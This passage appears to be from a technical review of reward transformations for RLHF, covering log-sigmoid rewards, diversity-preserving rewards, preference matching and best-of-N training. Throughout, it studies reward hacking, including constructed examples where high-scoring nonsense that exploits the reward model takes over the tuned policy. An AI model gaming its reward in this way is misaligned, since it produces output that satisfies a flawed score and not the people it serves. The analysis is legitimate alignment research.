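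Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking. With the raw reward, the helpful model tended to format its answers as lists, and the harmless model often told people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both patterns were much less common with the transformed reward. They also compared models at similar KL divergences, about 18 nats for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. The transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones, so it had improved weak answers more, and strong answers less, than the raw reward had.

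For the combined task, they compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. A response won if it beat the base policy's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better in both reinforcement learning and best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It was ahead even at low KL, where there is little reward hacking, so they credit that gain to the AND rule. The gap was much larger at high KL, where reward hacking badly affected the raw sum. However, this measure of success closely matches the AND rule's goal, so a provider willing to give up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would have less reason to prefer the log-sigmoid sum.

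### A cap on one side

A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0. The transformed reward therefore has a ceiling but no floor, and the ceiling limits how far the exact optimum can move from the base policy. Setting J equal to its maximum, β·log Z, and solving for the KL divergence gives

KL(π_r‖π_ref) = E[r]/β − log Z ≤ −log Z

where the average is over the optimised policy's responses. The inequality holds because r is never positive.

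At β = 1, Z is the average chance that a base-policy response beats the reference. If the reference is at the 85th percentile, at least 15% of responses score as high or higher, and each of those has at least a 50% chance of beating it. Z is therefore at least 0.075, so the KL divergence is at most −log 0.075, or about 2.6 nats. Using the raw score as the reward gives no such limit, because the score can be arbitrarily high.

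The transformed reward has no lower bound, but this does not weaken the limit, because removing bad responses adds little KL. Removing responses that hold half of the base policy's probability adds only 0.69 nats. But because the penalty is unlimited, a good response with a mistakenly low score can become very unlikely. At β = 1, scoring a response 10 points too low can reduce its odds by a factor of up to 22,000.

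The ceiling is much less restrictive when β is low. With the same reference, the argument gives a limit of about 1.9 + 0.69/β nats. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used β values from about 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed helpfulness, so the limit in their experiments was roughly 7 to 36 nats. The 2.6-nat limit therefore cannot explain their hacking results. They needed low values of β because the transformed reward levels off and would otherwise move the policy less than the raw reward does.

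A constructed example shows how the protection depends on β. Suppose the base policy gives a poor answer 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% of the time, and nonsense that exploits the reward model 0.1% of the time. Their scores relative to the reference are −2, 1 and 8.

| Policy | Poor | Good | Exploit | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Raw score, β = 1 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 82.1% | 5.36 |
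| Raw score, β = 2.17 | 47.2% | 46.9% | 5.9% | 0.39 |
| Transformed, β = 1 | 39.3% | 60.3% | 0.4% | 0.39 |
| Transformed, β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 89.7% | 10.3% | 1.82 |
| Transformed, β = 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 6.91 |

At the same KL of 0.39 nats, the transformed reward produces more good answers and far fewer exploits than the raw score, which agrees with the original experiments. At β = 0.02, however, the exploit's slightly higher reward is enough for it to dominate. The transformation reduces the reward for hacking, but a provider can undo this benefit by optimising harder.

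*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same weakness. It compared several transformations on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using proximal policy optimisation with β = 0.005. With the log-sigmoid reward, whose reference was set at the 85th percentile, the proxy reward still rose while the win rate fell. The table gives results after one pass through the training data, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, and its win rate here is measured against the starting model and corrected for answer length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

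| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid, bounded on both sides | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that the raw score caused, but left the model only roughly as good as it was before training. Without the length correction, the model's win rate was 53.8%, and its answers were over 70% longer than the starting model's. At β = 0.005, the theoretical limit on KL is about 140 nats, which is too high to restrain the model in practice.

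This was a harsh test because Fu and colleagues used the same low β for all the transformations, which by the scale rule restrained rewards with a wide range less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had compared their rewards at equal KL. The low β does not fully explain the result, because the two-sided sigmoid did well at the same setting. Fu and colleagues suspect that very large rewards disrupt the critic, the part of the algorithm that learns to predict future reward. This could account for some of the difference, since the log-sigmoid can still produce large negative rewards, but they did not test this separately.

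They also found that the reward model's predicted chance of winning tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8. The transformation uses that prediction as if it were a real probability. At β = 1 the error does little harm, because a response with a predicted chance of 1 gains at most a factor of 1.25 over one with a predicted chance of 0.8. At β = 0.02 the factor can reach about 70,000.

### What depends on the reference

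The reference determines how much the raw score affects the optimum. If it is far below every response, each one almost certainly beats it, so all the rewards are close to 0 and the model stays close to the base policy. If it is far above them, log σ(s − s_ref) almost equals s − s_ref, and the optimum is nearly the same as with the raw score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues advise choosing a reference that is good, achievable by the model, and in the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. Their default was the 85th percentile. They used lower references in the combined task because meeting two standards at once is harder. They set both references at the median for best-of-k sampling, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

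The KL limit also depends on the reference. At β = 1, it is 1.4 nats for a reference at the median, 2.6 at the 85th percentile and 5.3 at the 99th. A fixed reference, such as a refusal, can fall at any percentile. If only one base-policy response in a thousand scores higher than the refusal, the same argument gives a limit of 7.6 nats, and the transformation barely changes the raw score for most responses. An estimated 85th percentile has a milder form of this problem, since more or less than 15% of responses can score above it if the scores are not normally distributed.

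A percentile reference also compares an answer with the model's other answers, which may all be bad. Suppose the base policy gets a question right 5% of the time, and right answers score 4 points higher than wrong ones. The 85th-percentile answer is then wrong. With that reference and β = 1, a wrong answer has a 50% chance of counting as good, so the odds of a right answer over a wrong one can at most double, and the share of right answers rises only to 9%. With a right answer as the reference, the share rises to 59%. The raw score would raise it to 74%. The reward model is correct on this question, so levelling off the reward only reduces the improvement.

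## Rewards that spread probability over many good answers

The log-sigmoid gives nearly equal rewards to two answers that both score well above the reference, so if the base policy strongly favours one, the optimised model does too, however good the other is. A provider who wants variety, for example in story ideas, candidate molecules or opinions, needs a different reward.

### How the exact optimum can favour a few answers

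Tuned models often lack variety. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models, asked for a random draw, kept giving the same answer. Each further stage of tuning made this worse, even though the models could correctly describe the distribution they were meant to draw from.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a narrow distribution is often the correct solution to the problem the developer posed, rather than a fault in the training algorithm. Suppose the base policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. The table shows how often the exact optimum gives B.

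| β | Equal rewards | B's reward 0.1 higher | B's reward 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 0.0455 | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

When A and B have equal rewards, no value of β raises B's probability relative to A's. This is usual in mathematics and coding, where a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. When the rewards are unequal, a low β gives nearly all the probability to the higher-scoring answer, even if the gap of 0.1 is smaller than the reward model's error. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 between two answers with equal base probabilities makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A and B are equally likely only when B scores higher and β is exactly 0.1/log 9. Another pair of answers would need a different β, so tuning β can't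 balance them all.

Whether this counts as "mode collapse" depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes KL regularisation as preventing collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the base policy can give. That is true, but a probability of 0.0005% is too small to be useful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) has a more practical definition. It takes only correct and valid answers, groups them by meaning, and uses the exponential of the entropy as the effective number of different answers. Two equally likely answers count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. Collapse means that training substantially reduces this number. By this definition, unequal rewards can cause collapse even at the exact optimum, while equal rewards preserve any imbalance already in the base policy.

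*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the divergence that training minimises, the mode-seeking KL(π‖p), and approximates the mass-covering divergence in its place. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that cannot represent their target exactly. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target with either divergence. They also show that if a developer reverses the penalty itself, to KL(π_ref‖π), the optimum becomes β·π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x,y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards still have the same relative odds as under π_ref. A better divergence can stop training from losing part of the target, but if the target itself is narrow, the developer has to change the reward.

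### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a reward whose optimum gives all good answers the same probability. The provider sets a quality cut-off and leaves the reward unchanged below it. Among the answers above the cut-off, the one that the base policy is most likely to give becomes the anchor, z. Every answer y above the cut-off then gets

r̄(x,y) = r(x,z) + β·[log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

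The anchor keeps its own reward, and rarer good answers get a bonus. Putting this reward into the exponential tilt gives each good answer a weight, before normalisation, of

π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̄(x,y)/β) = π_ref(z|x)·exp(r(x,z)/β)

The right-hand side does not contain y, so all the good answers are equally likely. The method, called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), applies the inversion formula to a target that is flat above the cut-off.

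Suppose the base policy gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. Correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.5. Under the plain reward, the optimal policy gives A 79% of the time, B 9% and wrong answers 12%. MARA raises B's reward to 1 + 0.5·log 9, or about 2.1, and the optimal policy then gives A and B 46.5% of the time each and wrong answers 7%.

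Searching all possible answers for the anchor is infeasible during training, so the algorithm picks it from the good answers in the current batch. Changing the anchor shifts the reward of every good answer by the same amount, so they remain equally likely and only their odds against the answers below the cut-off change. The method discards all differences in quality above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, an answer that scores 0.81 becomes as likely as one that scores 0.99.

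GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with two correct answers. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the plain reward, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, across a range of β values. With MARA, many runs learned the format and gave the two numbers almost equally often.

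The theory explains only part of this result. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base policy favours, so some must have settled on 2, even though that is far from the exact optimum. Random drift during training probably caused some of the collapse, and MARA may have helped because its optimum lies halfway between the two extremes.

In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended chat prompts against a learned reward model. They ran MARA on top of a version of RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then used a different reward model to score answers to a separate set of creative prompts.

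| Method | Training reward | Score from the other reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The scores from the other reward model are some evidence against reward hacking, because a method that exploited errors in the first model would probably score worse on the second. The evidence on diversity is weaker. With the usual penalty, MARA's lead over RLOO in the number of distinct kinds of answer is about one standard error, and MARA's semantic diversity is the lowest in the table.

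The third test was in drug discovery, where chemists want many different candidates. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for language models that write molecules as text. On two tasks, each with two quality thresholds, MARA found 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules for the same number of reward calculations. These gains are about as large as the variation between the five runs of each method. The molecules also did not cover more of chemical space, since the number of structurally different groups barely changed in three of the four comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in the other.

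This is expected from the formula, because MARA makes individual outputs equally likely, and two slightly different molecules, or two wordings of the same idea, count as separate outputs.

### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

A provider may want a model's answers to questions of taste or opinion to reflect how people are divided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers are split 90–10 or 20–80, but a model that always names the majority's favourite doesn't show the size of the split. The paper calls the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

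Let s(x,y) be the Bradley–Terry score. Their target is

p(y|x) = exp(s(x,y)) / Σ exp(s(x,y′)), summed over all responses y′

With two answers, this is exactly the share of people who prefer each one. With the terms that depend only on the prompt left out, the inversion formula gives the reward as

r(x,y) = β·(s(x,y) − log π_ref(y|x))

In the transformed reward, the term −log π_ref cancels the base policy's probabilities, and the factor β cancels the 1/β in the tilt. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the base policy suggests coffee 80% of the time. Coffee's score is higher than tea's by log 1.5, or about 0.41. With the raw score as the reward, the optimal policy suggests coffee 86% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. With the transformed reward, it suggests coffee 60% of the time at any β. At β = 0.1, the transformed reward for coffee is about 0.1 lower than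 the reward for tea, because the base policy suggests coffee more often than people prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues reached the same target by changing the penalty and keeping the raw score. They asked which function R(π) makes the preference-matching distribution the maximiser of E[s + R(π)]. The condition for a maximum leads to a differential equation,

π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solutions are −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants make no difference, because C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible responses whatever the policy is. What remains is the average of −log π, which is the policy's entropy. They conclude that the standard KL penalty does not match preferences, but this holds only while the reward is the raw score. Subtracting the KL penalty from the transformed reward gives

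β·(s − log π_ref) − β·log(π/π_ref) = β·(s − log π)

which is their objective multiplied by β. A provider who controls only the reward can therefore get the same result without touching the optimiser.

With more than two answers, the target depends on how many wordings each suggestion has. If the model has two equally popular wordings for suggesting tea and one for coffee, the weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, and coffee's share falls from 60% to 43% even though people's tastes haven't changed. Real opinions can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so matching preferences over whole responses doesn't guarantee a match over opinions. Xiao and colleagues aim to match preferences only on prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. If a question has a correct answer, the model should not give a wrong one 20% of the time because 20% of annotators chose it.

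### Rewards that depend on what the model currently produces

MARA and preference matching use a reward that is set before training starts and stays fixed. Some kinds of variety need a reward that changes with the model, because whether an image adds variety depends on what else the model is producing. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a general recipe for such rewards in diffusion and flow models, which both turn noise into images step by step.

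Developers usually restrain these models by penalising changes to the individual steps, which is an indirect way to preserve the distribution of finished images. Passaro and colleagues add a penalty D(π) on that distribution itself, with weight λ, and maximise

E[r] − λ·D(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

They then ask how quickly D would grow if the model gave output y slightly more probability. Subtracting λ times that rate from the original reward gives the effective reward

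r_eff(y; π) = r(y) − λ·δD/δπ(y)

and the optimum is the familiar tilt with this reward:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r_eff(y; π*)/β)

The optimum π* appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula is a condition that π* must satisfy and cannot be evaluated directly. If D is convex, exactly one distribution satisfies it.

The reward has to keep changing as the model changes. Suppose a model produces two equally good kinds of image, 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Let D be half the chance that two samples are of the same kind, so that the penalty on each kind is λ times its current probability. With λ = 5β, the rare kind starts with a reward advantage of 4β. If the provider fixed the rewards at these values, the rare kind would rise to 86%, which only reverses the imbalance. If the provider instead updates the rewards as the model changes, the advantage shrinks as the rare kind becomes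 more common, and at the optimum it makes up 34% of samples.

During training, Passaro and colleagues generated a group of images for each prompt, estimated the extra reward from the group, and added it to the algorithm's existing score. They tried three penalties. The first, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distances between images within and across the two models' outputs. The second, Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of image features. The third rewards images that differ from the rest of the group, using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained on human judgements.

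The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with one set of prompts about arranging objects and another about rendering text. At equal task reward, the method increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the original model by up to 12%, compared with baselines that used the KL-style penalty. On the object prompts, the version with maximum mean discrepancy took only 7% more training time than one such baseline to reach a score of 0.95, and its diversity was 9% higher.

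Rewards of this kind can also train language models. In an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, a model had to find a path through a graph whose routes ran through different concepts, such as birds or fruits. Each attempt earned a bonus equal to the share of the other three attempts that used entirely different concepts. This made the model explore significantly more routes than it did under GRPO without the bonus. GAPO, which *Sample What You Say* describes, computes each answer's reward by starting at one, subtracting the answer's frequency in the group and adding its share under a uniform target. With four valid options, an answer that makes up 70% of the group gets 0.55 and one that makes up 5% gets 1.20. *Sample What You Say* adds that restoring variety is not enough when a user asks for a specific distribution, such as that of a loaded die.

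*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward by the answer's current probability. This works if each training step treats r/π as a fixed reward. Otherwise the objective is the average of r/π over the policy, which equals the sum of all the rewards for every full-support policy, so training has nothing to improve. With r/π held fixed, training maximises the sum of r·log π, which for positive rewards is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. An answer with half the reward of another ends up half as common, whereas under the exponential tilt it could almost disappear.

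### The danger of paying for rarity

Originality can make a good answer rare, but most rare text is rare because it is broken. A bonus based on −log π_ref has no upper limit and is largest for the strings to which the base policy assigns the lowest probability.

Suppose the base policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly gives the same score to 1,000 garbled strings, each with a base probability of one in a billion. Under the plain reward, the good answer is 100,000 times more common than all the garbled strings combined. MARA makes each string as likely as the good answer, so together they become 1,000 times more common than it. The bonus for each string is 18.4β, which is less than 0.02 at β = 0.001, so a developer looking for suspiciously large rewards would not notice it.

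GX-Chen and colleagues use the quality cut-off to keep bad answers from receiving the bonus, which works as long as the reward model scores garbled text below the cut-off. Ordinary training adds some protection, because it rewards only strings the model has produced, and a one-in-a-billion string will rarely appear in a run of normal length. But that protection depends on stopping far short of the optimum, and it weakens if the model drifts towards such text. Their experiments show that MARA can help in runs of practical length, but do not test what happens at its exact optimum.

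Xiao and colleagues first rewarded entropy over all possible text, with no cut-off, and the tuned models wrote unnatural sentences. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 after preference matching and about 7 after standard training. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. They suspect the cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Nearly all of these are meaningless, but even a small weight on each one can add up to most of the probability.

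The proposed remedy is to match preferences only among meaningful responses. For meaningless responses, the objective replaces −log π with −log(π/ε), where ε is a very small number. This adds β·log ε, a large negative amount, to the delivered reward for each meaningless response. The meaningful responses keep their correct relative proportions. The meaningless ones stay rare only if ε is small enough to outweigh their number and the provider can reliably tell the two groups apart.

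Compared with standard training, this conditional version reduced the KL divergence between the tuned model and the preference-matching target from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%). The target is computed from the reward model's scores, so a lower divergence means closer agreement with the reward model, even if the reward model misjudged how people's preferences are divided.

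Rewards that depend on the current policy can have the same weakness. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains language models to match a known distribution, using rewards derived from several divergences, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is at most log 2, but the reward derived from it is unbounded, so training needs smoothing to keep probabilities away from zero.

The image penalties are safer in this respect. DreamSim features have length one, so the bonus for being unlike the other images is bounded for a given λ. It can still go to a broken image, which is certainly unlike the others. Maximum mean discrepancy is better protected against this, because its bonus goes to images closer to the original model's outputs than to the current model's. If the measure is ordinary distance, a broken image far from both gains little. Passaro and colleagues also keep the usual penalty on the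 individual generation steps, to stabilise training and limit drift.

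## Rewards that imitate or anticipate picking the best of several samples

Best-of-N sampling can improve a model's answers without changing the model. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This is simple and works well, but each answer takes N times as much computation. With the right reward, a developer can instead train a model to give, in one attempt, the kind of answer best-of-N would have chosen.

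### The distribution of the best of N

Let F(x,y) be the quantile of response y, meaning the chance that a random base-policy response to prompt x scores no higher than y. Suppose that scores are continuous, so that two draws never tie. For best-of-N to return y, one of the N draws has to be y and the other N − 1 have to score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces y, so

p(y|x) = N·π_ref(y|x)·F(x,y)^(N−1)

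With N = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely as under the base policy, and a response at the median becomes 2,048 times less likely. The inversion formula gives the reward for this target as

r(x,y) = β·(N−1)·log F(x,y)

after dropping β·log N, which is the same for every response. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that with β = 1/(N−1) the reward is simply log F. Best-of-N is therefore the exact optimum of an ordinary KL-regularised problem, and N sets the regularisation strength. The reward resembles the log-sigmoid, with a random base-policy response in place of the fixed reference answer. It is steepest for poor responses: moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much reward as moving from the median to the very top.

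Under best-of-N, log F averages −1/N, so the KL divergence from the base policy is log N − (N−1)/N. The chosen response outscores a single base-policy response with probability N/(N+1), which is also listed in the table.

| N | KL from π_ref (nats) | Chance of outscoring one base response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

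Best-of-N does not in general match the tilt under the raw score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the two agree for very long responses if N grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response would need an N of about 22,000.

The continuous formula fails when scores tie, as they do whenever a checker only passes or fails an answer. Suppose the base policy gets a question right 30% of the time. The formula would give right answers a probability of 120% under best-of-4. The true probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, the chance that at least one of four draws is right. Sessa and colleagues give an exact formula that replaces the factor N with a correction between 1 and N. Ties also reduce the KL divergence, in this example from 0.64 nats to 0.45, and it cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, for any N. If best-of-N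 breaks ties at random, the relative probabilities of right answers stay the same as under the base policy.

### Rewards that depend only on rank

Doubling every score, adding 10 to each or taking exponentials leaves F unchanged, because F depends only on the order of the responses. The reward model's arbitrary scale therefore no longer matters. With raw scores, training shifts the policy more on prompts whose scores spread widely than on prompts whose scores lie close together, whereas quantiles run from 0 to 1 on every prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied considerably across prompts.

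The drawback is that the reward no longer reflects how much better one answer is than another. Even if all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, the best gets a quantile near 1 and the worst a quantile near 0, so training reinforces a trivial difference as strongly as a serious one.

The treatment of ties also matters. Suppose that 1% of base-policy answers to a hard question are right. Under the definition of F above, right answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0.99, a difference of only 0.01. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which gives right answers 0.995 and wrong ones 0.495. With a pass-or-fail reward, this gap is 0.5 however hard the question is.

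### Training towards best-of-N

Sessa and colleagues train a model to match the best-of-N distribution by minimising a weighted sum of the mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences. They fine-tune on best-of-N responses to minimise the mass-covering divergence, and use reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward to minimise the mode-seeking one. They estimate each quantile from a sample of base-policy responses.

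That estimate is unreliable for low-scoring responses. A response at the 5th percentile has a 44% chance of scoring below all 16 base-policy samples, which makes its estimated quantile 0 and its reward minus infinity. The practical version draws only two comparison samples and uses a cruder reward, which is −log 16 if the response scores below both and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals the intended value of log 0.5.

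A large N would require many samples, so Sessa and colleagues increase N in rounds. They train the model towards best-of-2, make the result the new starting point, and repeat. Each round ranks responses against the improved model, so N doubles each time, and ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024. By contrast, resetting the starting point with a fixed reward only divides β by the number of rounds.

On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method reached higher rewards at a given KL than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did with any of four values of β. Google used it to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. But the comparison used the same reward the models were trained on, so it does not test for reward hacking. Sessa and colleagues only conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to hack.

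In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) minimise the mode-seeking divergence alone. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared four training methods at many strengths. Their method supplied half of the points on both the reward-KL and win rate-KL frontiers. Best-of-N sampling did better than all four, so training recovered only part of its benefit.

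### A normaliser that anyone can compute

At the optimum, r − β·log(π/π_ref) equals β·log Z for every response. A developer who knew Z could therefore adjust π until this equation held, using single scored responses instead of the pairs that direct preference optimisation needs.

Estimating Z from samples is hopeless for many raw rewards, because a few rare, very high scores dominate the average of exp(r/β). Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. They use the quantile F itself as the reward instead. With continuous scores, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy, whatever the prompt or reward model, so

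Z = ∫ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1)

where t runs from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The optimum then makes the top response 10 times as likely as before and a median one 15 times less likely. Matrenok and colleagues describe this as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, here 11. The match is close near the top, but best-of-11 makes a median response 93 times less likely. A provider can also apply any other function f to the quantile, since Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β), which a computer can evaluate in an instant.

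The training loss is the squared error in the equation. Matrenok and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO); SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length; and REBEL, which fits differences in reward between two responses. They trained 225 models with each method. The table gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates of the best ones, for two base models and two sets of training data.

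| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| Quantile reward | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

The quantile reward has a clear lead on Llama but little or no lead on Mistral. On programming problems, scored by the share of tests passed, it reached 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model.

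These results are weaker evidence about quantiles than they seem. For the Magpie-Air models, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single base-policy response, so the reward was 1 if the training response scored at least as high and 0 otherwise. The training responses came from a stronger model and presumably won most of the time. More comparison samples helped steadily when the training responses came from the base policy itself, because the quantile then distinguishes between responses.

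### When users will sample the tuned model several times

Many systems apply best-of-N to a model after reward training, and the best model for that use differs from the best one for single answers. Suppose model A always gives a response at the 80th percentile of the base policy, while model B gives one at the 95th percentile half the time and one at the 40th the other half. When each model's single response is compared with one from the base policy, A wins 80% of the time and B wins 67.5%. When the best of four responses is compared with the base policy's best of four, A wins 41% of the time and B wins 77%. B's poor answers hardly matter in the second case because selection discards them.

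Balashankar and colleagues formalise this. A procedure T, such as best-of-4, turns a policy π into the distribution T(π) that users actually see. The developer wants T(π) to beat T(π_ref) as often as possible, minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_ref. They prove that for any such procedure there is a transformed reward whose ordinary KL-regularised optimum solves this problem. When the procedure is smooth enough, the reward for a response is the rate at which the final win rate W rises as π gives that response more probability:

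r(x,y) = ∂W/∂π(y|x), evaluated at the optimal policy

As with the diversity rewards of Passaro and colleagues, the reward depends on the optimum that it produces, so the two have to be solved together. If users draw only one response, the reward reduces to the quantile. For best-of-N with continuous scores, a response at quantile u gets

Φ(u) = −N²·∫ G(v)^(N−1)·v^(N−1) dv

where v runs from u to 1, and G(v) is the chance that the tuned model's response falls at or below the base policy's quantile v. The slope shows where improvement pays. Before training, G(v) = v, so for N = 4 the slope is 16u⁶. An extra point of quantile is worth 34 times as much at the 90th percentile as at the median.

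An attacker who asks a model the same harmful question N times needs only one bad response, so for safety Balashankar and colleagues also study worst-of-N, in which the lowest-scoring response counts. For N = 4, the slope before training is then 16(1−u)⁶, so nearly all the reward comes from improving the worst responses.

Solving the coupled equations over real text is infeasible. But Balashankar and colleagues show that, for procedures that depend only on rank, the win rate and the KL divergence are the same for every base policy and reward model with continuous scores. A developer can therefore compare transformations on a toy model before training. In these calculations, the simple functions e^(10u) and −e^(−10u) did almost as well as the exact solutions for best-of-4 and worst-of-4 respectively. The log-quantile, which is nearly ideal for single draws, did worse in both cases.

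Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Calibrate: draw 100 base-policy responses to each training prompt, score them, and use them to convert raw scores into quantiles.
2. Transform the quantiles with the function chosen for the procedure.
3. Train with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation.

With 100 samples, the standard error of a quantile near the 95th percentile is about 0.02, and an error of that size changes e^(10u) by about 24%. So the function that suits best-of-N is also sensitive to errors in ranking the best responses.

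Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2 S, with a larger PaLM-2 model as the judge. Compared with the best existing method, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries of Reddit posts. It raised the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. With the plain quantile as the reward, it also matched or beat the other methods on single answers. The judge agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are less certain.

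### When the reward model is wrong

Best-of-N is unaffected by how far an exploit outscores the other samples, but it still returns the exploit whenever it ranks first. The table shows the effect of best-of-N on the earlier example of poor answers, good answers and high-scoring nonsense.

| N | Poor | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 58.8% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 95.7% | 1.6% |
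| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

At N = 16 the result is excellent, and better than any policy in the earlier comparison of raw and log-sigmoid rewards. By N = 1,000 most answers are nonsense. Most answers would also be nonsense from a model trained with ten rounds of best-of-2, if it reached its exact optimum.

Soft best-of-N smooths best-of-N by drawing N responses and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). A very low β recovers best-of-N, and a very high β recovers the base policy. As N grows at a fixed β, the result approaches the exponential tilt. In the example, the exploit's share then levels off at its value for the raw score in the earlier comparison, instead of rising towards 100%. A higher β lowers that share but leaves more poor answers.

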